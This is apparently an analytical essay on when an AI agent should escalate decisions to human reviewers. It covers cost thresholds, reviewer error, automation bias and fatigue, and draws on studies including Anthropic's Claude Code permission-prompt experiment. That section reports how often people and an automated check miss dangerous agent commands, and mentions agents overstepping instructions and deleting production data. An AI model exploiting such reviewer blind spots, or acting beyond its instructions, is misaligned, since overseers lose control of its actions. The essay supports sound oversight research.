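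Suppose the reviewer's chance of error is twice the square of the agent's. This curve is only a convenience, but it is close to the figures in the table. Under this assumption, review is worthwhile when the agent's chance of error is between about 3% and 47%, or p is between 0.53 and 0.97. It isn't worthwhile when p is above that range, because the agent is almost certainly right, or below it, because the reviewer is guessing too.

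The width of the band depends on how much a review costs relative to a mistake. If a review costs at least an eighth as much as a mistake, the band disappears and the agent should never ask. If it costs 0.2% as much, as on the takeover ticket, and errors in both directions cost the same, the band covers nearly the whole range, from a 0.2% chance of error to 49.8%.

A reviewer can also be worse than the agent on some cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a second classifier that is excellent on one group of inputs and close to guessing on the rest. A rule based on confidence would pass on low-confidence inputs first, but those outside the second classifier's specialty are bad ones to pass on. Similarly, a fraud specialist who can't read Portuguese might receive a complaint written in Portuguese.

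However, getting the lower edge of the band wrong usually costs little. Needlessly escalating the ambiguous charge loses £4. If the reviewer is no worse than the agent, a needless escalation can never lose more than the price of the review, £12 here.

### When the agent lacks facts

Now suppose the agent is unsure about a disputed charge because it can't open the merchant's delivery record, but the specialist can. The agent's chance of error is again 0.50, while the specialist's is 0.10. Acting alone costs £200 and escalating costs £52, so review saves £148, about four times as much as on the doubtful ticket. If this were the only kind of ambiguous charge, a single threshold would work again, because the saving from review would grow steadily with the agent's doubt.

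An ambiguous case can therefore be the worst one to escalate, if the available facts don't settle the question for anybody, or the best one, if they would settle it for someone who had them all. Charusaie and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a chest X-ray, where the radiologist may have the patient's medical records while the AI system has only the image.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such facts are worth in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI system's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes on why the X-ray was ordered. The AI system was trained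 on about 250,000 X-rays but not on clinical histories, which are hard to collect for legal and practical reasons.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent overall can still have useful information that the agent lacks.

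Both kinds of ambiguous ticket look the same to the agent, which puts its chance of error at 0.50 on each. Mozannar and Sontag describe the hard part of the task as deciding when to defer without access to the expert's extra information. If the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, it should use the average gap. If the gap is 0.40 on tickets the specialist can resolve and 0.02 on the others, the average exceeds 0.03 once more than about 1 in 38 ambiguous tickets is the resolvable kind. A team that doesn't know why its agent is unsure should therefore escalate its ambiguous cases, provided the extra work doesn't make the reviewer less accurate. To keep them with the agent, the team needs evidence that reviewers can't resolve them.

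### Telling the two kinds apart

One way to get that evidence is to send a sample of ambiguous cases to two reviewers who work separately. If their mistakes are unrelated, reviewers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of decisions with two options, while reviewers who are each right 52% of the time will agree on about half. Low agreement is fairly good evidence that the facts don't settle the matter, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

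In a second test, the team gives one group of reviewers the full file and another only what the agent had, much as the radiology experiment added or withheld the clinical history. If both groups do equally badly, the extra facts aren't helping. The team can also give the agent the missing record on old cases and check whether it becomes both more confident and more accurate.

These tests describe groups of cases, but the agent has to decide individual ones. The results become useful when the team can link them to something the agent can see beforehand, such as the type of dispute or the existence of a delivery record it has no permission to open. The agent could then escalate a 50% case with such a record and handle a 50% case itself when it has already read everything.

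*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal theory around a related quantity, the overlap between what the person knows and what the AI knows. In the model, this overlap and the AI's capability determine whether working together helps, does harm or is worse than automation. The paper also models people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest on the same evidence.

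### Dividing cases between people and AI

The best evidence that dividing cases this way helps comes from an experiment on fact-checking. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants had a link to a Google search for each statement and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

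In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Their overall accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But people did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was outside that range. When the estimate was 50%, the AI could do no better than guess, while people were right 62% of the time.

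The second stage used new participants to test five ways of dividing the work. Four appear below alongside the AI working alone. The fifth, which gave people a coarser version of the AI's probability, did about as well as giving them the exact figure.

| Who judged the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
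| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The best division of statements between the AI and people, based on the AI's confidence, was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people with the AI's help. It also cut the average human time per statement by more than half, because people never saw the statements that the AI handled.

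This experiment needed only one threshold, at a p of slightly under 0.7, with no middle band, because people were most useful where the AI was least sure. The second stage helps to explain why. Without the AI's probability, people were right on 64% of the statements that the AI was unsure about, 61% of those it rated probably false and 74% of those it rated probably true. They were no less accurate on the uncertain statements than on those rated probably false, so the reviewer's error did not rise steadily with the agent's doubt, unlike in the table of disputed charges. One plausible reason is that people could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which would make many of these statements ambiguous only to the AI.

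The experiment counted correct answers but not the cost of reviews. The researchers estimate that, on a sample of 5,000 statements, the best policy sends 45.5% to people and raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over the AI alone. That is about 20 reviews for each additional correct answer, so the average review is worthwhile only if it costs less than a twentieth as much as a mistake. A team with expensive reviewers would have to use them only on the statements where the gap was widest.

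The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. By itself, it was right on 86.4% of the statements. The share worth sending to people fell to 13.9%, and the benefit of sending them fell to 0.4 percentage points, or roughly one additional correct answer for every 35 reviews.

This estimate reuses the human accuracy measured in 2024, so it assumes that people do as well on statements the new model gives a 50% chance as they did on statements GPT-4o gave a 50% chance. That may overstate the reviewers' accuracy, since a stronger model probably resolves the easier statements first and remains unsure about the ones people can't settle either. If so, the true benefit is below 0.4 points, and better agents will produce more ambiguous cases that aren't worth escalating.

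The two experiments also provide some evidence for letting reviewers decide ambiguous cases without seeing the agent's uncertain prediction. In the radiology study, the AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was highly confident and made their diagnoses worse when it was uncertain. The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. They calculated that most patients would be best served by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. In the fact-checking study, showing people the AI's probability for statements it was uncertain about made no detectable difference.

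### Cases with no agreed right answer

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answer, and for some ambiguous cases nobody knows it. Most of the conditions in the radiology experiment have no definitive test, so the researchers combined the judgements of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, and counted a diagnosis as accurate if it agreed with the combined judgement.

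The fact-checking study used the answers recorded in an existing database. When the researchers checked 50 of its statements themselves, they disagreed with the recorded answer on three and found too little information to decide three more. Such problems were much more common among the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol contradicted the database. The researchers examined 20 of these and judged the recorded answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. This sample is small, but it suggests that many of a good agent's apparent errors may be faults in the recorded answers.

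Errors in the recorded answers distort the gap as well as the two error rates. If a share r of the recorded answers to a two-way question is wrong at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2r. With one recorded answer in ten wrong, a true gap of 0.035 is measured as 0.028. If c/L is 0.03, the team would then stop escalating cases that are worth reviewing.

Reviewers sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose five moderators split three to two on whether a sarcastic comment is abusive. Counting the minority as wrong gives h = 0.4, but that number only measures disagreement with the majority. If both decisions are defensible, either one does little harm by the organisation's own standards, so L is small and improving accuracy is not a reason to pay for a review.

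The organisation may have other reasons to involve a person, such as wanting someone accountable to make the choice or being legally required to, but the calculation should count that benefit of review separately. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, it would be cheaper for whoever owns the policy to settle it once and write the answer into the agent's instructions than to pay a moderator to decide it each time.

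### Holding, checking and reversing

For the ambiguous charge that nobody can settle, acting has an expected cost of £200 and asking has one of £204. When both choices are this bad, the agent should look for a third option. The expected cost of any option is its price plus the remaining chance of error multiplied by what an error would then cost.

The agent could gather facts itself. Suppose an automatic request for a receipt costs £5 in delay and irritation, 60% of customers reply, and a reply cuts the agent's chance of error from 50% to 5%. The average chance of error falls to 23%, and the expected cost is £97, less than half the cost of acting immediately or asking the reviewer. If the case remains doubtful, the agent can still escalate it, and the reviewer will have a better file.

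Without web search, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on about 80% of statements. Sending its doubtful cases to people would have raised that by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, while giving the model web search raised it by 6. The database of answers is online, so the model might have found some of them, though the researchers think its many remaining errors are evidence against this. If reviewers keep resolving cases by opening a record that the agent can't read, giving the agent access to that record may be more worthwhile than refining the threshold.

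The agent could also take a step that it can reverse. Suppose it gives the customer a provisional credit, and the merchant's evidence arrives within a month. If the credit turns out to be wrong, the organisation recovers it nine times in ten, at a cost of £40 each time, and otherwise loses the full £400. A wrong credit then costs £76 on average, so the expected cost is £38 when p is 0.5. Freezing the account on the takeover ticket is also reversible.

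Holding a case for a week is worthwhile only if new information, such as a delivery record, is on its way. Otherwise, holding a disputed charge amounts to refusing the claim and also keeps the customer waiting. People can also learn to exploit reversible steps. If customers discover that a vague complaint earns an immediate credit, more of the vague complaints will be false, fewer of the credits will be recoverable, and £38 will no longer be the right figure.

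## How often are human reviewers wrong, and do they miss what the machine misses?

The fraud specialist who misses 30% of the agent's mistakes is hypothetical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, found in a measured test that people approved dangerous commands from an AI agent 86% of the time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment that compared people with an automated check on an AI agent's commands. The agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to stop before running a command so that the user could review it and approve or reject it. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing that default with "auto mode", in which the automated check blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

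### One planted command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

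The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
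| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' miss rate, m, was therefore 0.864. With so many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Testers also missed more as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the planted commands early on and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Figures from ordinary use suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

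Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of single commands, which shows that people do object when they see a reason to. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for a different approach, so the gap is too crude to measure inattention.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users see no prompts in those sessions, so the human miss rate is 100%.

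### What this miss rate does to the threshold

At a miss rate (m) of 0.864, the 1/(1 − m) multiplier raises the effective price of a £4 review to £4 ÷ 0.136, or about £29. At the miss rate the testers reached after 50 prompts, the effective price is £80.

A £29 review costs more than the £15 lost by getting a refund wrong, so the agent should never escalate such a refund to a reviewer at that price. The table covers the takeover ticket, where a mistake costs £2,000, and leaves out false alarms.

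| Reviewer's miss rate | Effective price of a £4 review | Takeover threshold | Saving from review at p = 0.9 | Saving from review at p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £4 | 0.998 | £196 | £56 |
| 0.30 | £5.71 | 0.997 | £136 | £38 |
| 0.864 | £29 | 0.985 | £23 | £4 |
| 0.95 | £80 | 0.96 | £6 | −£1 |

The threshold barely changes, but the saving almost disappears, so a team that looks only at the threshold won't notice how little the reviewer is helping. At a p of 0.9, asking costs £177 and acting costs £200, so the agent should still escalate rather than act. But £177 is far too much to pay for a reviewed ticket when the agent could freeze the account at an expected cost of £36.

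Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which matters because a tester who blocked everything would have caught every planted command. The 3% rejection rate in ordinary use gives a rough ceiling, because rejections include both useful blocks and false alarms. If nearly all the commands were safe, users can't have blocked much more than 3% of the safe ones. If a specialist had a 3% false-alarm rate and the testers' miss rate, then at a p of 0.97, reviewing the takeover ticket would stop being worthwhile once a needless freeze cost more than about £140. That limit was £780 for the specialist who missed 30% of wrong proposals and blocked 5% of right ones.

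### How far the figure carries over

Entering 0.864 for every reviewer would be a mistake. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Someone whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

More importantly, each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, whereas a fraud specialist who receives only escalated tickets might find a mistake in one of every ten, and so has reason to expect mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence about people asked to approve every action an agent takes, but much weaker evidence about people who see only the cases the agent escalates.

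Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, to support a decision in which it had a commercial interest. But the published counts let anyone check the arithmetic, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design flaws to explain.

Some evidence also comes from real sessions. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do different work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

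These results don't show that the agent should act unchecked. The study compared a human reviewer with an automated one, and the automated reviewer also makes errors. In the earlier post, Anthropic found that the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so the 11% in the later study is consistent with the earlier result.

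At the takeover ticket's prices and a p of 0.97, acting alone has an expected cost of £60, and asking a reviewer who performs as badly as the testers has an expected cost of £56. A nearly free check that misses 11% of mistakes and blocks 0.4% of right actions would bring the expected cost down to about £7. The case for removing the reviewer therefore depends almost entirely on having another check to replace them.

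Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with a catch rate of 13.6% if people catch more when they examine one important change than when they click through their sixtieth prompt. The study measured only the second situation.

### Do people catch what the check misses?

If the automated check misses 11% of dangerous commands and a human reviewer misses 86%, the two together should miss about 9.5% (0.11 × 0.86), but only if the reviewer is as good at catching the commands the check missed as at catching the others.

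The testers were less likely to block commands that the check missed than commands that it caught. They blocked 137 of the 937 it caught (15%), but only six of the 116 it missed (5%). If their decisions had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would arise by chance in fewer than one study in a hundred, provided that each command counts as a separate test. The sample of missed commands is small, and the true rate at which testers block them could plausibly lie between 2% and 11%.

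Adding the person therefore raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Someone who reviews only the commands the check has let through misses 110 out of 116, a miss rate of 0.948, which raises the effective price of a £4 review to £77.

An agent and its reviewer, or in this case two reviewers, make dependent errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The simplest explanation here is that some commands look more innocent than others, and both a program and a person miss those. The post doesn't give the number of different commands the testers saw. If many of the 116 misses came from a handful of commands, each shown to dozens of testers, the result reflects those commands more than people and machines in general.

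There is also reason to expect real users to do better than the testers on these cases. Anthropic examined the check's earlier misses and found that in most of them the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, while the check can only infer it from their messages, so these are cases of the kind described in the previous section, where the machine lacks facts that a person has.

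The experiment was unlikely to show that advantage, because nobody in the study had asked for the planted commands or owned the projects. An attentive owner might catch far more than 5% of what the check misses, but a real owner may not still be attentive after 50 prompts.

Dependence between the reviewers' errors can change the decision even when both reviewers are much better than the testers. Suppose an automated check with an 11% miss rate screens takeover tickets before the specialist sees them, and the agent's p is 0.97. About 0.34% of the tickets that pass the check still contain mistakes, so the expected loss is £6.80 per passed ticket. A £4 review is worthwhile only if the specialist catches at least 59% of the remaining mistakes.

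A specialist who normally catches 70% would qualify if that rate held for what the check misses. But the testers' catch rate on the check's misses was only 38% of their overall rate. If the specialist's rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop to 27%, and each £4 review would save only £1.80. The team would then do better to let the screened tickets through, or to pay for a reviewer who works from different evidence.

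### The nuclear engineers' formulas

Nuclear plants have long relied on one person to check another's work, and their engineers needed estimates of how reliable that checking was before anyone had good data. Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the US nuclear regulator in the early 1980s. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009) trace THERP's estimates to data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert judgement.

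THERP defines two tasks as independent if the chance of failing the second is the same whether or not the first went wrong, and as dependent otherwise. An analyst starts with N, the probability that the checker would fail at the task in isolation, and picks one of five levels of dependence. A formula then gives the probability that the checker fails given that the first person has failed. When a person reviews an agent's proposals, that conditional probability is the miss rate, m.

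The specialist in the earlier examples was wrong 5% of the time when deciding afresh. With high dependence, m is (1 + 0.05)/2, or 0.525. If p is 0.97 on the takeover ticket, the expected cost of asking is £4 + 0.03 × 0.525 × £2,000, which is £35.50. The other levels of dependence work the same way.

| Dependence | Formula for m | m when N = 0.05 | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | £7.00 |
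| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.098 | £9.85 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.186 | £15.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.525 | £35.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | £64.00 |

Letting the agent act alone costs £60, so asking the specialist is worthwhile at every level of dependence except complete dependence. In that case, the specialist makes the same mistake as the agent, and the organisation pays £4 for a review that doesn't correct it.

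The three middle formulas move m a twentieth, a seventh and a half of the way from N to 1, so the miss rate can't fall below those fractions. Under high dependence, a specialist who never errs alone would still miss half of the agent's mistakes. Training that cut the specialist's own error rate from 5% to 1% would lower m only from 0.525 to 0.505, saving £1.20 a ticket. Reducing the dependence from high to low would save more than £25 a ticket.

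THERP's developers chose the fractions by judgement, to give believable answers. They discarded an earlier scale, on which low dependence meant a quarter of the distance, because it made too big a jump from zero dependence. They advised analysts to use real data instead of the formulas wherever it existed.

The Claude Code counts are data of that kind. The testers' miss rate was 0.864 overall and 0.948 on the commands that the check missed. The increase is 62% of the distance from 0.864 to 1, somewhat above THERP's "high" level of dependence. Because there were few catches, the true figure could be from about 20% to 80%, so the safest conclusion is that it is wrong to assume zero dependence.

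THERP's estimates of how reliably people notice errors were often higher than the Claude Code result. In one example, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. The first instrument seems slightly off, so the technician adjusts it. When the second seems off too, the analysts assume a 90% chance that the technician gets suspicious and rechecks the equipment. If not, they assume the third won't raise suspicion either. The miss rate is therefore 10%, falling to 0.1% for an error big enough to look strange at the first instrument. These figures are also judgements, but the technician handles the equipment and sees the same problem repeatedly, whereas a Claude Code user sees a single line of text once.

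### What makes a reviewer depend on the agent

Kelly and Boring describe a simplified method, derived from THERP, that sets the level of dependence between two tasks based on whether the same crew performs both, whether they happen close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues arrive in between. Only some of these factors transfer to software, where "the same place" may just mean the same screen. The presence of new cues transfers best. A specialist who reads only the agent's summary and proposed action gets no new cues, but would get some by opening the customer's login history.

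How the check is done matters too. THERP rates a taxpayer's check of a return as highly dependent on the original sum if the taxpayer adds the same column in the same direction. Adding from the bottom up instead reduces the dependence to low. But if a tax form contains an ambiguous instruction, the taxpayer will probably misread it the same way again, so THERP assigns high or complete dependence however careful the check is. Ambiguous cases can therefore raise m for the same reason that they raise h.

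Reviewers can make many errors without those errors depending on the agent's. Kelly and Boring give the example of stress, which makes operators worse at every task but creates dependence only if it changes how the tasks relate, for instance if stressed operators start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor. Similarly, a tired fraud specialist may misread tickets at random, which only lowers accuracy, or may cope by going along with the agent, which creates dependence.

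The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to just assign a level to the dependence between one human failure and the next, but it has since moved towards explaining that dependence. Its newer model traces how the first failure changes the conditions under which people attempt the next task. For an AI agent, this means asking how a wrong proposal affects the person reviewing it.

### Automation bias

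Seeing a wrong proposal can lead a reviewer to agree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines automation bias as people accepting a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. It distinguishes this from anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Both can raise m without changing h, because the specialist can still decide a ticket from scratch as well as before. A team that tests its specialists on tickets with no proposal attached will therefore underestimate how many of the agent's mistakes they approve. The team can measure the bias by giving people the same cases with and without the agent's wrong answer. If they get 20% of the cases wrong alone and 50% wrong after seeing the answer, it has raised their error rate by 30 percentage points.

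Reviewers can miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. A tester who approved a dangerous command may have trusted Claude Code's judgement, skipped reading the command, or read it without understanding what it would do. The Claude Code study can't distinguish these causes, which have different remedies. Hiding the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a view should help with misplaced trust, but it won't help a reviewer understand the command.

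The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites other researchers' finding that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This may explain why users reject so many plans and so few commands. Someone who has just examined a plan may feel that they have already approved the commands that follow. This would save a lot of time when the agent keeps to its plan, but would make it harder to notice when it doesn't. A dangerous command that the plan gave no sign of, like the planted ones, would then get the least scrutiny.

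*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that gives direct evidence on what happens when people see a machine's answer. Participants saw a case with an AI prediction, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks below, so more than a quarter of the predictions people saw were wrong.

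| Task | People alone | AI alone | People shown the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The first column also gives h, the error rate of people deciding afresh, as 45% for hotel reviews and 19% for birds. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, it was 31%. None of these participants were specialists in the task, but the figures suggest that a team should show that its reviewers achieve the 5% in the ticket examples before relying on it.

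On the bird pictures, people clearly corrected the AI. The AI was wrong on 27% of pictures, while people's final answers were wrong on 10%. Even if all their errors were AI mistakes they had let through, their miss rate was at most 10 in 27, or 37%. They were also more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, so hiding it would have been a mistake on this task.

On the hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's predictions were less accurate than the AI, so they must have overturned more right predictions than wrong ones. Their overall accuracy doesn't show whether they had automation bias. We would expect a score of 69% from people with a severe automation bias who accept 91% of all predictions, right or wrong, which gives them a miss rate of 0.91. We would also expect it from people who overturn 26% of the right predictions and miss 45% of the wrong ones. These people may have no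 automation bias, because 45% is no higher than their error rate when working alone.

For a support desk facing the takeover ticket's prices and a p of 0.73, asking the first group costs about £498 a ticket and asking the second costs about £255, although both are right 69% of the time. Acting alone costs £540, so either group is worth asking, even though both are less accurate than the agent. But a team can't tell which group its reviewers resemble from a study that reports only accuracy.

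### What 106 experiments found

The two tasks illustrate the main result of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did separately and together. The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

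| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI's help, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In almost all of these experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This worked well when people were better at the task than the AI, as with the birds. When the AI was better, involving people made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

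If they are right, then as agents improve, AI will do better alone on more tasks, and reviewers will become less able to tell a good proposal from a bad one while bad proposals become rarer.

This result is weaker evidence for letting the agent act alone than it may seem. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, but did not treat some errors as worse than others. Even the hotel-review participants were worth asking when errors were weighted unequally. The comparison is also with whichever party did better over a whole task, but an agent that escalates selectively only needs a reviewer who is better on the escalated cases, as people were in the fact-checking experiment.

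Results also varied widely around the average. About 98% of the spread in the comparisons with the better party reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular review desk. The type of task explains some of the spread. Combinations did worse than the better party when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as a reviewer does with an approve or block button. They seemed to do better when people produced something open-ended such as text or images (g = 0.19), but the evidence was too weak to rule out zero.

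Having the AI explain its answer or display its confidence, two popular remedies, made no detectable difference on average to how well humans and AI performed together. These experiments therefore offer little support for trying to help a weak reviewer by adding the agent's reasoning to the approval screen. However, they predate current agents, whose explanations are more detailed and may be either more useful or more persuasive.

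Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that decision tasks went badly because the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and that giving each the parts it does better would work. Only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

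## Does sending more cases to the reviewer make the reviewer worse?

The calculations so far use a fixed reviewer error rate, h, to set the threshold. But h also depends on the threshold, which determines how many cases the reviewer sees and how many of them contain mistakes. A fraud specialist with 20 tickets a day can open the login history on each one, but with 200 a day has to skim. And if nearly every ticket is fine, the specialist may stop expecting to find anything. So if a team measures h at one threshold and then changes the threshold, the measurement may no longer be accurate.

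### Setting a threshold when h depends on load

Suppose the reviewer decides each case afresh and makes more errors as the share of cases escalated, s, goes up:

h = 0.05 + 0.2s.

The reviewer is then wrong 5% of the time when the agent escalates almost nothing and 25% of the time when it escalates everything. Suppose also that the agent's chance of error is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and that c/L is 0.02. All these figures are invented. The costs below are averages per case, as a fraction of L.

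If the agent never asks, it is wrong 20% of the time, so the average loss is 0.200. If it always asks, the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time and each review adds 0.02, so the average loss is 0.270, which is worse than having no reviewer.

For the policies in between, let t be the chance of error above which the agent escalates, which is 1 minus the threshold. The agent keeps a share t/0.4 of the cases, with an average chance of error of t/2, so its own mistakes cost t²/0.8. It escalates the remaining share, s = 1 − t/0.4, at a cost of h + 0.02 each. The total is

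t²/0.8 + s(h + 0.02).

If a team assumes the reviewer is fresh, it sets h at 0.05, and its agent escalates whenever its chance of error is above 0.07. That is 82.5% of cases, and the team expects a total cost of 0.064. But at that load h is 0.215. The agent's own mistakes cost 0.006 and the escalated cases cost 0.825 × 0.235, or 0.194. The total is 0.200, the same as if the agent never escalated. The exact tie is a coincidence. If the reviewer's error rate rose any faster with load, this threshold would cost more than having no reviewer.

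The team could instead look for a threshold that is consistent with the h it produces. Both t = h + 0.02 and h = 0.05 + 0.2s must then hold. Since s = 1 − 2.5t, substituting gives t = 0.27 − 0.5t, so t is 0.18. The agent then escalates 55% of cases, h is 0.16, and the total cost is 0.140.

There is still a better threshold. When t is 0.18, a case right on the threshold costs the same whether the agent acts or asks. But keeping that case away from the reviewer also makes the reviewer slightly more accurate on all the others. To include this effect, write the total cost in terms of s alone:

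0.2 − 0.33s + 0.4s².

This is lowest when s is 0.33/0.8, or about 41%, where the cost is 0.132.

| Policy | Threshold (p) | Share escalated | Actual h | Cost per case (fraction of L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | – | 0% | – | 0.200 |
| Always ask | – | 100% | 0.25 | 0.270 |
| Assume a fresh reviewer | 0.93 | 82.5% | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| Match the threshold to the actual h | 0.82 | 55% | 0.16 | 0.140 |
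| Lowest cost | 0.765 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.132 |

To minimize cost, the agent should escalate when its chance of error exceeds c/L + h + s × (the rate at which h rises with s). The last term, which the fresh-decision rule lacks, is the harm that one more case does to the review of all the others. Here it is 0.41 × 0.2, or about 0.08, which is four times the cost of the review itself.

A team that only measures h and resets the threshold won't settle on the best policy. Suppose it first escalates 82.5% of cases, finds that h is 0.215 and resets the threshold accordingly. Escalation drops to 41%, which happens to be the optimum. But h has now fallen to 0.13, so the team concludes that the reviewer can take more cases and raises escalation to 62%. Further corrections move it to 52%, then 57%, and eventually 55%. To stay at 41%, the team has to know how fast h rises with load, so it needs to measure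 h at two or more loads.

An approve-or-block reviewer gives a similar result. If the miss rate is 0.3 + 0.5s, where s is the share of cases escalated, and there are no false alarms, the loss is lowest, at 0.142, when the agent escalates 49% of cases. The loss is 0.180 if the agent always asks and 0.200 if it never asks.

### Why more cases mean more errors

One reason is that the reviewer has less time for each case. Suppose a specialist has 300 minutes a day and, as in the earlier example, misses 30% of mistakes in a three-minute review and 9% in a six-minute one. If the agent escalates 100 tickets containing 10 mistakes, the specialist has three minutes for each ticket and misses three mistakes on average. If the agent escalates only the riskiest 50, containing eight of the mistakes, the specialist has six minutes for each and misses about 0.7 on average. Adding the two mistakes in the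 tickets that weren't escalated brings the total to 2.7, which is slightly lower than when the specialist reviewed all 100, even though the example assumes no fatigue.

Another reason is fatigue. The Claude Code testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, but the figures for professionals show a proportionally smaller decline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, in which the detection rate falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. That fall would raise the effective price of a £4 review from £5.13 to £6.06, whereas the testers' decline raised it from about £24 to £80.

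Fatigue can also increase false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who wrongly flagged 17% of healthy cases in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. An increase like this would matter a great deal wherever blocking an action needlessly does serious harm.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

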